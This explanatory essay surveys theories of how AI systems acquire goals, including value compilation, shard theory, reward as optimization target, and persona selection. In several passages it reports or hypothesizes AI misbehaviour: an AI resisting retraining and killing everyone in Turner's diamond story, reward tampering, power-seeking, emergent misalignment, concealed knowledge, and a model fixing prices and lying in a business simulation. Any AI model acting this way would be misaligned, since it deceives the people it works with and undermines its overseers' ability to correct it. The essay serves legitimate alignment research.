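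Goals that have no variable in common, such as a taste in fruit and an opinion on the Oxford comma, can coexist. If two goals conflict, the planner has to weigh them, which Ruthenis suggests it could do by minimizing the expected sum of their activation strengths. He could not find a general description of the resulting trade-offs, which depend, for example, on how each goal's strength grows with distance from its target. Suppose one goal is to stay 10 steps from an enemy and another, twice as strong, is to reach a coin 2 steps from the enemy. If strength grows in proportion to distance, the best position is at the coin, and the weaker goal has no influence. If strength grows with the square of distance, the best position is a compromise, about 4.7 steps from the enemy.

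When a planner always sacrifices one goal for others, it can break that goal into parts and look for another way to merge them. A smoker who wants to be healthy might realize that they smoked to relax and feel cool, and buy a stylish fidget toy instead. Ruthenis doesn't claim that all goals must reduce to one. Even after many rounds of merging, the planner may have a short list of goals and the trade-offs between them.

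### How experience changes the result

The outcome also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. Ruthenis imagines a person who likes looking at spiders, likes reading about their biology, and wants to flee when one is nearby, all with equal strength. In a country with few spiders, this person often looks at pictures and reads articles, and merges the two pleasures into "I like spiders". They discover the fear only after moving somewhere full of spiders. They might then decide that they like spiders from a distance, or suppress the fear because it keeps conflicting with what they believe they value. If they had lived among spiders from the start, the fear would have balanced the interest, and they might have concluded that spiders are neat but unnerving.

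The early merger matters because it goes beyond the evidence. Neither pleasure involved being close to a live spider, but "I like spiders" also covers that situation, so the combined strength of both pleasures counts against the fear.

Such a mistake is easier to undo if the original heuristics survive. Ruthenis suggests that in people, a merged value becomes its own habit and receives the reinforcement that used to maintain the original heuristics, which may then die out. A network with frozen weights keeps its original heuristics, so it could undo a bad merger and try again. It might therefore reach the same result whatever order it learned things in, although that result would still consist of stand-ins for reward.

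Learning more about the world can also undermine a goal. In the mildest case, a valued thing turns out to consist of parts. Someone who cares whether a friend is happy can learn about gut bacteria without starting to care how the bacteria are arranged. If the valued thing turns out not to exist, the planner has to return to the goals from which it built the value. A believer who loses their faith might realize that they had wanted a higher purpose and a sense of belonging, and look for both elsewhere. Many cases fall in between, as when people stop believing in souls and transfer their concern to minds. If a goal was never built from others, the planner has no earlier goals to return to, and Ruthenis thinks it may just have to ignore that goal.

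Some heuristics affect the merging itself. They might block any reasoning that ends in hating a friend, or stop the merging early, which is how Ruthenis explains people who follow moral rules without looking for a deeper principle. These heuristics can influence the result far more than their strength would suggest. The planner can also make mistakes, or adopt a ready-made ideology as a shortcut. Ruthenis concluded that developers could not choose starting values and trust them to develop into something safe. He preferred to remove the learned values as soon as general-purpose search forms and connect the search directly to human values, or to corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).

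### Whether a planner would merge its goals

Merging goals takes effort and can go wrong, so the planner needs a reason to do it. Ruthenis points out that checking a long list of goals before every action is slow, and that a planner that pursues different goals at different times can undo its own work. Narrow goals can also stop applying in new surroundings. Someone who knows only the customs of one small community would be lost in an alien civilization, while someone who wants to satisfy everyone's preferences would still know what to aim for. Training might also build in a drive to merge, since the planner's heuristics are a good stand-in for reward only in combination.

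In *Value systematization* (2023), the AI researcher Richard Ngo describes a similar process, in which an agent comes to see its old values as instances of simpler and broader ones. His clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximizing welfare. The process balances simplicity against preserving existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism. Most people give conservatism too much weight to become utilitarians. They also merge some values much more readily than others, looking for principles behind their moral judgments but rarely behind their taste in food.

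Ngo expects AI systems to start with a mixture of values that earned reward, such as obedience, curiosity and appearing trustworthy, and to behave acceptably at first. A system could then combine curiosity and a liking for new tools into a desire for power over the world, or combine obedience and human morality into a goal of doing what people would want in some idealized setting. This change might come only after training, much as a politician may not think seriously about what to do with power until after winning the election. Values can also become narrower. If a system values resources in general and then trains in an environment where money is the only resource, it may end up valuing only money.

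Ngo thinks advanced AI may merge its values less than people do, because artificial networks have more capacity than brains and so less need for simplicity. He accepts that the idea is speculative. The closest example he could give from existing networks was grokking, which he attributes to a bias towards simple solutions.

Ruthenis has since given up part of his own account. In a comment on *Value systematization*, he asks why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, even if W neatly explains all three. He now thinks that agents form broader goals to save effort when they plan on a larger scale. If x stands for the details that an agent cares about and e for a large-scale summary of them, the agent can score the summary by

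u′(e) = E[u(x) | e]

which is the average value of the details, given the summary. An agent that cares only about Alice and Bob might work to improve the economy, because a good economy makes it likely that they are doing well. It would drop the economy if that stopped being true. Ruthenis thinks people's values drift because they forget which goal was the original one.

Ngo replies that the original values are often too vague to preserve. A rule against lying may not settle what counts as a lie, or what to do when honesty conflicts with kindness, and any answer changes the rule. He compares this to how Darwin's theory both explained and changed the idea that organisms suit their environments. Ruthenis answers that understanding a whole machine doesn't change how one of its gears turns, and wouldn't change a desire for that gear to turn once a minute. Who is right probably depends on the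 value. A target of 5 units of lamp oil means the same thing everywhere, so a planner could keep it and use brightness as a shortcut. A learned tendency to be helpful is much less precise, and a planner in a new situation would have to decide what being helpful requires.

### Coherence and sure losses

The best-known argument that capable agents will have consistent goals is that inconsistent goals lead to sure losses. Suppose an agent prefers a shield to a map, boots to a shield, and a map to boots, and will pay one coin to swap an item for one it prefers. If it starts with the map, it swaps it for the shield, then the boots, and then the map again. It now has the same item it started with and three fewer coins.

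Goals that depend on context can also lead an agent to pay to switch back and forth. A game character might pay for boots whenever it sees a coin on a high ledge, and pay to exchange them for a shield whenever it sees an enemy. This is wasteful if it keeps switching before it can use either. But if it collects the coin and then blocks the enemy, it is adapting to its situation. A change in what an agent pursues is therefore not enough to show that it is inconsistent.

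Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between uncertain prospects meet a few conditions of consistency, some utility function u describes them. The agent always chooses as though it were maximizing

p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + …

where each o is a possible outcome and each p its probability. From this, many writers on AI have concluded that people should expect a much more intelligent system to look like a maximizer of expected utility. If people could spot a way to exploit it, it could spot the same flaw and correct it.

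Shah replied in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this description excludes nothing. Take any policy, and let h now stand for everything that has happened so far and a for the next action. Then define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The policy scores the maximum of 1 at every step. A robot that only twitches therefore maximizes expected utility, and nobody can exploit it, because it doesn't seem to have any preferences to exploit. The theorem is more informative if utility depends only on the state of the world at a given moment, but it gives no reason to think that an AI system's preferences take that form.

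Shah denies only that intelligence alone implies goals. He agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot, and he expects that a system with an explicit utility function inside it would usually be goal-directed, since the function would have to be fairly simple. In AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, Grace accepts that coherence is compatible with any behaviour. She still thinks the argument has force, because an agent that someone can describe as coherent may have inconsistent preferences of its own, and pressure to correct them would change what it does. Ronny Fernandez's reply, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), similarly calls Shah's argument technically sound but incomplete.

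Training can supply some of this pressure. If it rewards a network for the coins it holds at the end of a level, it will discourage trading in circles, even though those circles would rank highly under some utility function. This pressure comes from the reward, so it is absent where trading in circles doesn't reduce the reward. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) goes further than Shah and disputes that the theorems show that agents must either maximize expected utility or waste resources. For instance, an agent with no preference between two very different things can still avoid sure losses by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

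Only experiments can show how strongly real training pushes networks towards consistency. But even a perfectly consistent agent can care about any number of things, as long as it makes fixed trade-offs between them. The character in the cave could keep wanting both oil and torches, at a fixed rate of two units of oil to one torch, without losing coins to inconsistency. The threat of sure losses is therefore a reason for a planner to weigh its goals consistently, but not a reason to replace them with a single goal such as brightness.

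## Shard theory: many values that keep control of planning

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner start where Ruthenis does, with a network full of reactions that past reward has strengthened. But in their shard theory, some of these reactions develop into values that use planning, and no separate planner takes control from those values. They first proposed it as a theory of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes shards as influences on decisions that reinforcement has formed and certain contexts activate.

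Pope told Filan (2023) that he starts with people because nobody fully understands human values, so developers who try to specify them will probably leave something out. He would rather copy the process that produces those values. He compares this to copying a painting by hand instead of photographing it. The image is less exact, but the copy may reproduce the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, which could turn out to matter.

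### What the theory assumes about the brain

Shard theory assumes that the parts of the brain that make decisions learn nearly everything after birth. Pope accepts that genes lay out the cortex and build some circuits directly, but he thinks the starting layout holds very little information about behaviour. That layout resembles a neural network's weights before training.

Turner's main argument for this is that genes can't attach a feeling to a concept that doesn't exist yet. Researchers struggle to find the concept of a tree even in a fully trained network. To make people afraid of death directly, the genome would have to specify where the brain will store the concept of death before the brain has learned it. Critics point to twin studies, which suggest that genes account for part of the variation in people's biases and political attitudes. Defenders of the theory answer that mathematical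 ability is heritable too, although genes probably don't encode any mathematics. Genes could affect how well certain brain regions learn without determining what they learn.

The brain then learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next and correcting its errors, which gives it a world model. It also learns from crude reward circuits, which respond to things such as sugar and strengthen the thoughts and actions that led to them. Pope compares prediction to a language model's pretraining, and reward to the reinforcement learning that follows. He attributes most of a mind's abilities to prediction and thinks a relatively small amount of reward directs them.

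### How a baby comes to value juice

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who likes juice. At first, the baby waves its arms and happens to bring a pouch of juice to its mouth. The sugar triggers reward. Credit assignment, the process that works out which earlier activity contributed to a reward, then strengthens the link between seeing a pouch nearby and grabbing it. This link is only a reflex, because the baby doesn't have to represent juice as a goal.

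On other days the pouch is further away, and the baby has to turn round or crawl to get the juice. Reward strengthens these movements too, each in the situation where it worked. They all come to depend on the concept of a juice pouch, which the baby has learned by predicting what it sees. Later, its world model can represent a pouch that is out of sight. If the thought of a pouch in the next room leads the baby to crawl there and drink, reward strengthens both the thought and the habit of acting on it. The collection of reactions now affects the baby's plans as well as its movements, and Pope and Turner call it a juice-shard.

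They describe shards as bidding for plans. This is a metaphor: an active juice-shard makes the baby more likely to settle on plans that, according to its world model, lead to juice. A simple formula can illustrate it. Let aᵢ(c) be how active shard i is in context c, and vᵢ(P) how strongly it favours plan P. The total support for the plan is

B(P, c) = a₁(c)v₁(P) + a₂(c)v₂(P) + …

Suppose the juice-shard gives crawling to the kitchen a score of 3 and staying with a parent a score of 0, while a shard for company gives crawling −1 and staying 1. If both shards are fully active, crawling totals 2 and staying totals 1, so the baby crawls to the kitchen. If the juice is out of sight and the juice-shard is only half active, crawling totals 0.5 and staying still totals 1, so the baby stays. If the activations never changed, B would be an ordinary utility function with a fixed weight for each value.

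A shard doesn't need to plan to influence planning. In *Shard Theory in Nine Theses*, Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC) explains that a juice-shard might bring up a memory of juice because doing so has led to juice before. If bringing up the memory has never led to juice, the shard is no more likely to do it than anything else at random. Lamprey brains work somewhat similarly. Separate regions, for tracking prey or fleeing predators, send signals of varying strength to the striatum, which holds back every action except the one with the strongest signal.

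Values about people could form in the same way. In CHAI's example, a friend's smile triggers reward, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The resulting shard is about the friend rather than the feeling of reward.

Pope adds that values affect which plans come to mind, as well as how people choose between them. Someone who wonders how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear. Habits and skills also affect which plans come to mind, and Pope distinguishes them from values partly by whether people want to keep them. A programmer who knows Python best might happily take a pill that made them better at JavaScript, but few people would take one that made them less kind.

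The theory's focus on context agrees with what psychologists know about conditioning. However, *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* argues that the theory leaves out top-down influences in the brain that may make value learning less dependent on context. If those influences are strong, humans are weaker evidence that values stay dependent on context than Pope and Turner suppose.

### Reward strengthens what led to it

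In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner (TurnTrout) disputes researchers' common description of reinforcement learning as producing a system that tries to maximize reward. Suppose someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as "it'll be fun to see my friends" and "the pizza shop is nearby". If none of those thoughts was about reward, the person becomes more likely to go out for pizza, but no more likely to seek reward for its own sake.

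Turner's argument concerns model-free methods such as REINFORCE, whose updates have the form

Δθ = η R ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and η is the step size. The reward scales the change to the weights, and the rest of the formula depends on what the network was computing when it acted.

A tiny network shows why this matters. It decides whether to pick something up. Its input x₁ is 1 if trash is in view, and x₂ is 1 if the network predicts a reward. The probability that it acts is

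p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))

and after a rewarded action each weight changes by ηR(1 − p)xᵢ. Both weights start at zero, so p is 0.5. Suppose the network picks up some trash without predicting a reward, and ηR is 1. Then w₁ rises to 0.5, while w₂ stays at zero because x₂ was zero. The network now acts 62% of the time when it sees trash, but a predicted reward has no effect on it. Turner asked why anyone would expect an early network to base its actions on reward any more than on the blue walls of the room it happens to be in.

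The trash-collecting agent may eventually learn that a button controls its reward. It can then predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that the trash would stay where it is. An agent that values putting trash away would reject this plan. Turner thinks most people avoid becoming addicted to reward for the same reason. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that presses the button by accident before it can foresee the result, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee this.

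LawrenceC gives the opposing argument that as training covers more kinds of tasks, fewer stand-ins for reward fit all of them, so training should favour systems that pursue something close to reward itself. Turner replies that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies it, and like Soares he points to human evolution as a counterexample. Training also reinforces only behaviour that actually occurs. In the discussion of LawrenceC's summary, a defender of Turner's view imagines that AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft, could earn a million points through a glitch that requires 300 exact actions. Even with a 50% chance of getting each action right by accident, it would succeed about once in 10^90 attempts, so training would never strengthen the behaviour that earns the most reward.

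This shows that a system can earn high reward in training without being a reward maximizer. It doesn't rule out a reward maximizer if thoughts about reward are already common and successful. The same defender estimated a 2–5% chance that agents end up deciding mainly on the basis of something very close to reward, and about a 60% chance that they care about it to some extent.

### Training an AI to value diamonds

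Turner applies the theory to AI in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), a story about how training might produce an AI that makes large numbers of diamonds. He chose diamonds because they are much simpler than human values. The AI in the story kills everyone, but Turner doesn't count this as a failure because he only wants to know whether training can instil a chosen value. He made up many of the details and expects many to be wrong.

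The network first learns to predict a lot of data, which gives it a concept of diamonds. It then learns to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them. Next, its trainers reward it for approaching diamonds. Because the network already has the concept, the easiest change to its weights is probably one that makes it approach when it recognizes a diamond nearby. The trainers also penalize it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects, so that it doesn't learn to approach gems or shiny things in general. They do this early, before the network understands its training well enough to change its behavior just to pass.

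The tasks get harder, from walking across a room to playing chess and solving mazes, with a diamond at the end of each. Reward strengthens the diamond-shard every time, but it strengthens maze-solving only in mazes. The trainers also offer the agent a choice between two diamonds for certain and a 50% chance of five, and reward it for taking the gamble, which gives 2.5 diamonds on average. This makes the agent care more about the expected number of diamonds.

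By this stage, the network has a planning loop. The diamond-shard connects to it and favours changes to a plan that lead to more diamonds. The AI can therefore form plans that reward has never strengthened, such as taking over server farms. It also develops other shards, including ones for power and winning games, and weaker ones for reward and human approval.

The AI then begins to predict its own behaviour. Someone who wants pretzels only when they are near a bag of them has to know this to predict whether they will walk past one. Similarly, the AI learns which situations activate which shards, and how further training would change them. It avoids changes that would lead to fewer diamonds. It also discovers that its shards sometimes interfere with each other. One might make it go and look at some nearby diamonds and miss a chance to acquire 100 others, when it could have acquired the 100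 first and looked at the nearby ones afterwards. Turner calls the eventual settlement between the shards a "values handshake". It leaves the AI with a stable utility function that covers several things, with diamonds the most important.

Turner argues that such an AI would not choose to fool its own diamond detector, even though that would be easier than making diamonds, and compares it to a person who values time with friends. That person could look for a way to trick themselves into feeling that they had it, but they reject the idea because they can foresee that it would lead to daydreaming alone.

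*Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* argues that training could easily instil goals about glittering things, or about being close to diamonds, instead of the intended one. Turner agrees that the diamond-shard might not form properly and sees this as one of the main ways the story could fail. But he expects fairly simple changes to training to help, and he doesn't mind extra shards as long as the one for diamonds is strong. Other critics say the theory doesn't explain how a reaction such as "approach a diamond if one is near" develops into shards capable enough to reach an agreement with each other. The harder tasks and the planning process are meant to explain this, but Turner describes them only in outline.

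### The exchange between Turner and Ruthenis

In comments on *Value Formation*, Turner distrusts arguments about what training would select for, because a design could score well and still never develop. Ruthenis replies that he tried to consider which small change would help at each point, not only which final design would be best.

They also differ on how much the planner's origin matters. Turner suspects that the planner comes from the heuristics themselves. If five heuristics all depend on whether the far side of a room is reachable, a network under pressure to be simple will use one shared calculation for all five. Enough sharing could produce general-purpose search. The heuristics would then have directed the search from the beginning, and Turner sees no reason for them to lose control of it later. Ruthenis accepts that search may begin this way, but expects the same outcome however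 it begins.

His reason is that heuristics contain knowledge that an agent can't use flexibly while it stays in that form. Suppose someone camping in a forest hears crunching noises at night and is suddenly alert, without knowing why. The reaction helps only when the noises occur. If the camper works out that it protects them from ambush, they can camp away from a waterfall that would drown out the noises, teach their child what to listen for, and watch for movement in the grass. They can also ignore the reaction in a forest that they know has no predators. Ruthenis thinks the same process leads from avoiding ambush to avoiding death, and then to still broader goals.

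Turner could accept most of this example. Understanding a reaction makes it more useful, but the understanding can still serve the original value. The camper who moves away from the waterfall still wants to avoid an ambush. Turner therefore asks why more general shards couldn't direct the search, rather than the search directing this process.

Ruthenis replies that training pushes advanced systems in this direction whether or not it serves the shards' values. Given enough time, a planner whose only goal is to maximize the training reward could rebuild any useful heuristic and replace heuristics that stopped working in a new environment. A set of context-bound values can't do this as reliably, so the planner would get at least as much reward everywhere and more in unfamiliar environments. Ruthenis expects a practical system to keep fast heuristics for familiar situations, with a planner of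 this kind controlling them.

This argument has a weakness, because the planner is sure to match the heuristics only if its goal is the training reward, and Ruthenis himself argues that training can't easily give it that goal. A planner pursuing an imperfect reconstruction of that goal might discard a heuristic that was earning reward for a reason the planner had missed. Ruthenis also considers the benefits of rebuilding heuristics more carefully than the time and mistakes involved.

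Turner asked what value compilation would do to a network with one shard for diamonds and another for ice cream. Ruthenis answered that the two goals would stay separate and the planner would weigh them against each other. Turner thinks of utility more as a measure that settles trade-offs in a given context than as something an agent maximizes everywhere. For example, an ice-cream shard might have no further influence after 1,000 ice creams. Ruthenis replied that a planner could still maximize its chance of getting all 1,000. An agent might instead accept the first plan that is good enough, but for a very capable planner that plan might already be close to the best.

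The disagreement matters most for an AI with a shard that values people. Turner doesn't see why such a shard would support plans in which people die. Ruthenis agrees that it wouldn't, but expects the planner to act on its own interpretation of the shard. In an example he admits is unrealistic, the shard is indifferent to people losing their thumbs, a weaker shard favours it, and the planner finds a way to satisfy both. But this could also happen if the shards stayed in control. In the formula for bids, a strong shard that is indifferent to a plan adds nothing, so a weak shard in favour of the plan can decide whether it is chosen. The example is therefore stronger evidence that gaps in a value are dangerous than that a planner will take over.

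The two accounts are closer than the argument suggests, because Turner's diamond story also ends with a stable utility function. LawrenceC lists the claim that agentic shards will seize power among the main theses of shard theory. The accounts differ on how the final goals relate to the earlier values. In Turner's version, the strongest shards settle their conflicts and preserve what they were already steering towards. Ruthenis expects the planner to replace the earlier values with broader goals, and to overrule the earlier values where they conflict with those goals.

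### Behaviour in an unfamiliar situation

The two views make different predictions for Turner's robot in a warehouse where the diamonds are in closed boxes and a games console stands by the door. On shard theory, the robot's behaviour depends on which shards the warehouse activates. If its diamond-shard responds only to visible diamonds, the robot may walk past the boxes. If the shard can influence plans, the robot may read the labels and open the boxes. In either case, seeing the console may activate its game-playing shard and make it stop to play, even though it could play just as easily after collecting the diamonds.

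Ruthenis would expect much the same from a robot whose planner was still weak. But once the planner was in control, the robot would decide how much games matter compared with diamonds and apply that trade-off whether or not it could see the console. It would open the boxes even if none of its old reactions applied, and develop new reactions suited to the warehouse. Ruthenis gives the example of a child who has learned to be studious but ends up somewhere his study habits no longer fit. If being studious has become an explicit goal, he can work out new habits.

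Successful planning in the warehouse would therefore not show which account is right. A better test is to change a cue that doesn't affect what the robot can achieve, such as by replacing the console with a photograph of it. If this changes what the robot pursues, its values still depend on context. If it doesn't, either a planner has unified the robot's goals or one shard has become active in almost every context, as the diamond-shard does in Turner's story. Turner later reported evidence of several context-dependent shards in a network trained to solve mazes.

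### Later changes to the theory

Turner has revised his argument about reward more than the rest of shard theory. In 2022 he assumed that a network would develop other values before it learned what reward was. That order is plausible for a baby or a robot that learns from scratch, but a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning starts. In the tiny network, this means x₂ can be 1 from the start. If the network picks up trash while predicting a reward, both weights rise to 0.5, and a predicted reward alone makes it act 62% of the time. Turner now accepts that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward in this way.

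In a later essay about the language models of 2025, Turner gives two more reasons to think reward-seeking is more likely than he once did. Models have read that clever AI systems always pursue reward, and may act accordingly. He also now believes it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a model prioritize reward. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a system that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. He would count himself wrong if a system chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and also tried to influence the reward signal, without having been told or shown how to do so.

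Turner distinguishes this from finding an unintended way to complete a task, which language models often do, for example by writing the expected test answers into a program. To support his prediction, he cites an experiment in which Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to tamper with its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model had little inclination to tamper, but a system that never tampers could still choose ordinary actions because they bring reward. Turner acknowledges that nobody knows how to test for that reliably, since different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

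Turner has also used the theory to warn that there is a decent chance an AI will come to seek power for its own sake as well as for its users. Many tasks require an AI to gain resources or influence, and training strengthens whatever computations do this successfully. In a clarification paraphrased in the discussion of *Intrinsic Power-Seeking*, he adds that the desire for power belongs to the whole system and that the strengthened parts are not small agents with desires.

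Turner has said that he burned out before he could develop the theory beyond its basics. He also said he turned to experiments because he hadn't yet confirmed some of its central assumptions. The theory's scope is still unsettled. One contributor to *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks it describes current language models fairly well, but expects more intelligent and reflective systems to become maximizers, possibly of reward.

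## Agency learned by imitating people

Ruthenis and the shard theorists disagree about what ends up in control of planning, but both describe reflexes growing into heuristics and then into a general ability to plan. Elias Schmied doubts that this happens even in people. In an essay written in 2023 and published in 2026, he argues that human planning is a collection of separate habits that people pick up from one another, with no general planning algorithm behind them. In a note added in 2026, he writes that language models clearly pursue goals in complicated coding tasks, but do so by imitating human planning habits, and that later training reinforces the best of these habits.

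### Planning as a set of habits

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives the example of someone who wants a certain cake and orders it well in advance. He describes this as the brain planning with its world model. Schmied, who also likes cake but has never thought of ordering food a week ahead, suspects that people who do so learned the habit from others. In his account, they vividly imagine only eating the cake, and the rest is a story they have heard, that if you order food, it will come.

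Schmied's main argument is that delayed rewards are hard to learn from. By the time the cake arrives, the person has done many other things that might have caused it. Suppose they make 1,000 decisions in a week, and each affects how well the week goes by about the same amount. If they could learn only by comparing good weeks with bad ones, they would need roughly 1,000 weeks, or 19 years, before the effect of one decision stood out from the rest. Schmied thinks that brains never solve this problem and that people copy long-term plans instead.

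Someone whose world model includes the fact that orders lead to deliveries doesn't have to discover this through reward. Schmied asks how they came to know it. Somebody probably told them, which supports his view of where the knowledge comes from, but people can use facts they learned from others in plans of their own. One reader described planning a move to Britain. He compared visas, worked backwards to when he needed to graduate, and read about earlier applications to estimate his chances. Schmied replied that the reader had probably absorbed such facts and strategies because he wanted to be a diligent person who knows how to get his way. That might explain why the reader remembered that visas exist, but not how he made the dates fit together.

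Schmied also relies on introspection. In 2022 he spent about two months trying to model his own mind, and whenever he had an impulse that looked like long-term planning, he found only a simple pattern triggered by whatever he was thinking about. This is weak evidence, because people can't observe most of what their brains compute. For example, people judge distance partly by comparing the images from their two eyes, but they don't notice themselves doing it.

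His observations of behaviour are harder to dismiss. Most drug addicts, he writes, don't make long-term plans to get drugs, even though drugs are among the strongest rewards. Teenagers look at colleges near the end of school largely because that is what people do at that age. He concludes that long-term goals can be quite unrelated to the reflexes that reward builds, and that shard theory is "exactly wrong". The example of addicts doesn't settle the matter, though, because someone who can plan well may not care much about next month.

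### From many authors to one character

Schmied's view fits language models better than it fits people, because a model is pretrained to predict text, most of which people wrote. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story that a pretrained version of Claude completed. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he has been pursuing it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda doesn't know.

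One way to write down what the model learns is

P(next word | text) = Σₖ P(k | text) × P(next word | text, k)

where k runs over the kinds of author or character who might be producing the text. If the text so far reads like the work of a careful engineer, characters who test their code get more weight. Many of these characters pursue goals, and their goals conflict. The sum as a whole has no goal beyond matching the text.

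A writer known as janus made this idea influential in 2022, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. In janus's terms, the model was a simulator and its characters were simulacra. The simulator was like the laws of physics, and the simulacra were like the things that obey them. The laws of physics apply to both players in a chess game and favour neither. Similarly, GPT-3 could work out a smuggler's route across several borders and then, if the story went that way, write the guards who caught him, and the smuggler's goals lasted only until the scene ended.

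janus also gave a reason to think that the model had no goals of its own. Since the text in pretraining doesn't depend on the model's output, training gives the model no incentive to steer events or to make the text more predictable. One critic complained that talk of simulacra doesn't explain how language models work. It certainly leaves open whether the smuggler's plan comes from a search or from remembered pieces of other plans.

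An AI product needs one dependable character. Developers first created one through prompting. In 2021, for instance, researchers put fourteen conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. Developers now train the network further on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the persona selection model, this training mainly refines the network's representation of the Assistant, whose traits and goals then largely determine how the product behaves.

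The theory helps explain emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to slip security flaws into code that users had asked for, it also began to express a desire to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would write the responses in the training examples. Suppose the network initially assigns a 99% probability to a helpful Assistant and 1% to a malicious one. Suppose also that a helpful character would insert a flaw unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, one example raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1%. In the experiments, adding such a request to the training prompts did prevent the wider misbehaviour.

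Training doesn't literally apply Bayes' rule, and Marks and colleagues think that treating it as pure Bayesian updating is somewhat too strong. But there is also evidence from inside the networks. Researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controls emergent misalignment and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters. The new behaviour therefore seems to draw on a type of character that the model had already learned. In another experiment, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. It is hard to see how training could have rewarded this goal, but it is a standard one for dangerous AI in stories.

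A different experiment shows that the trained network is more than a neutral simulator. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user message offering it one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip, and cut the message off just before the result. One task was among those the Assistant most prefers and the other among those it least prefers. In one version, the network continued with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other result 1% of the time. The pretrained network, which had not yet learned to play the Assistant, typically gave each result a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences had therefore influenced how the trained network continued the user's message.

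How much agency lies outside the character is unclear. At one extreme, the network could be an alien actor with its own aims that plays the Assistant only as long as this suits it. At the other, it could be like an operating system, with every goal belonging to the characters that run on it. Marks and colleagues also describe a case in between. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, and training rewards it for denying any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, so studying only their motives would not reveal that the system as a whole conceals what it knows.

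### Blends of simulator and agent

*Simulators vs Agents*, a series of forum posts from 2025, treats real systems as blends of tool, agent and simulator, in proportions that depend on how developers train them. Chess shows the difference between a simulator and an agent. A network trained to imitate grandmasters plays to win, but it also blunders wherever a grandmaster probably would. If a network is instead rewarded for winning, its training doesn't favor reproducing those blunders.

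Developers of language models combine the two methods, and the series proposes how an agent could then grow inside a simulator. WillPetillo, Herrington and colleagues (2025) recall in *Lenses, Metaphors, and Meaning* that part of the series is about where in a network each mode might be found. They guess that the earlier layers keep simulating while the later layers develop an agent that uses the result. They picture this as a conversation between a simulated chess grandmaster and a newcomer rewarded only for winning. At first the newcomer plays whatever the grandmaster recommends. Then it starts to ask for reasons and notices where playing like a grandmaster differs from playing well. Eventually it chooses its own moves and consults the grandmaster only about how the pieces move.

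This is speculation, and one reader suggested two other outcomes. An agent might form from parts of several existing simulations, or a single simulated character might grow until it displaced the others. In the second case, the agent could keep much of that character's personality.

WillPetillo and colleagues expect a longer gap between action and feedback to push a system towards long-term planning, because nothing else will earn the reward. Schmied argues that the same gap stops a learner from discovering planning at all. Both can be right, because delay makes planning more valuable but also harder to find by trial and error. A learner that has already copied a rough planning routine therefore has a great advantage over one that starts with nothing. Reward can then improve the routine, although how much it adds in current models is disputed.

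### What the view implies for safety

If Schmied is right, agency has no simple core for training to find. Soares's sharp left turn would then be less likely, since it depends on general thinking skills carrying over from one field to many others. A system's planning would extend about as far as the habits it had copied. Schmied also thinks agentic behaviour is much less likely to emerge if it is neither in the training data nor directly rewarded.

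He is also somewhat less worried about hidden goals. If a planner develops deep inside a network, penalizing bad behaviour may only lead it to find ways around the penalties. If planning is a behaviour like any other, developers can see and correct it directly. This works only to the extent that the planning appears in the text, and language models can also plan in their activations. Correcting the text could even teach a model to write acceptable plans while something else determines its actions.

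Marks and colleagues give a reason for optimism that holds even if an AI system's plans aren't visible. If the system's bad behaviour comes from human traits such as ambition or resentment, researchers know roughly what to look for in its activations, because the network represents the same traits when it processes text about people. Developers can also change which characters the network learns about. In a 2026 experiment, adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

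Goals learned from human text may not be good. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Many businesspeople have done the same, so the model may have been imitating them, but it may also have worked out for itself that these tactics would be profitable.

### Where the first planners came from

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes sees only two practical ways for an AI system to find actions that achieve something difficult. It may imitate people who can already do it, or it may want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about. He agrees with Schmied that today's language models depend almost entirely on imitation. But he thinks people depend on search, because humans went from the Stone Age to a global economy with the same brains and no outside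 examples to copy.

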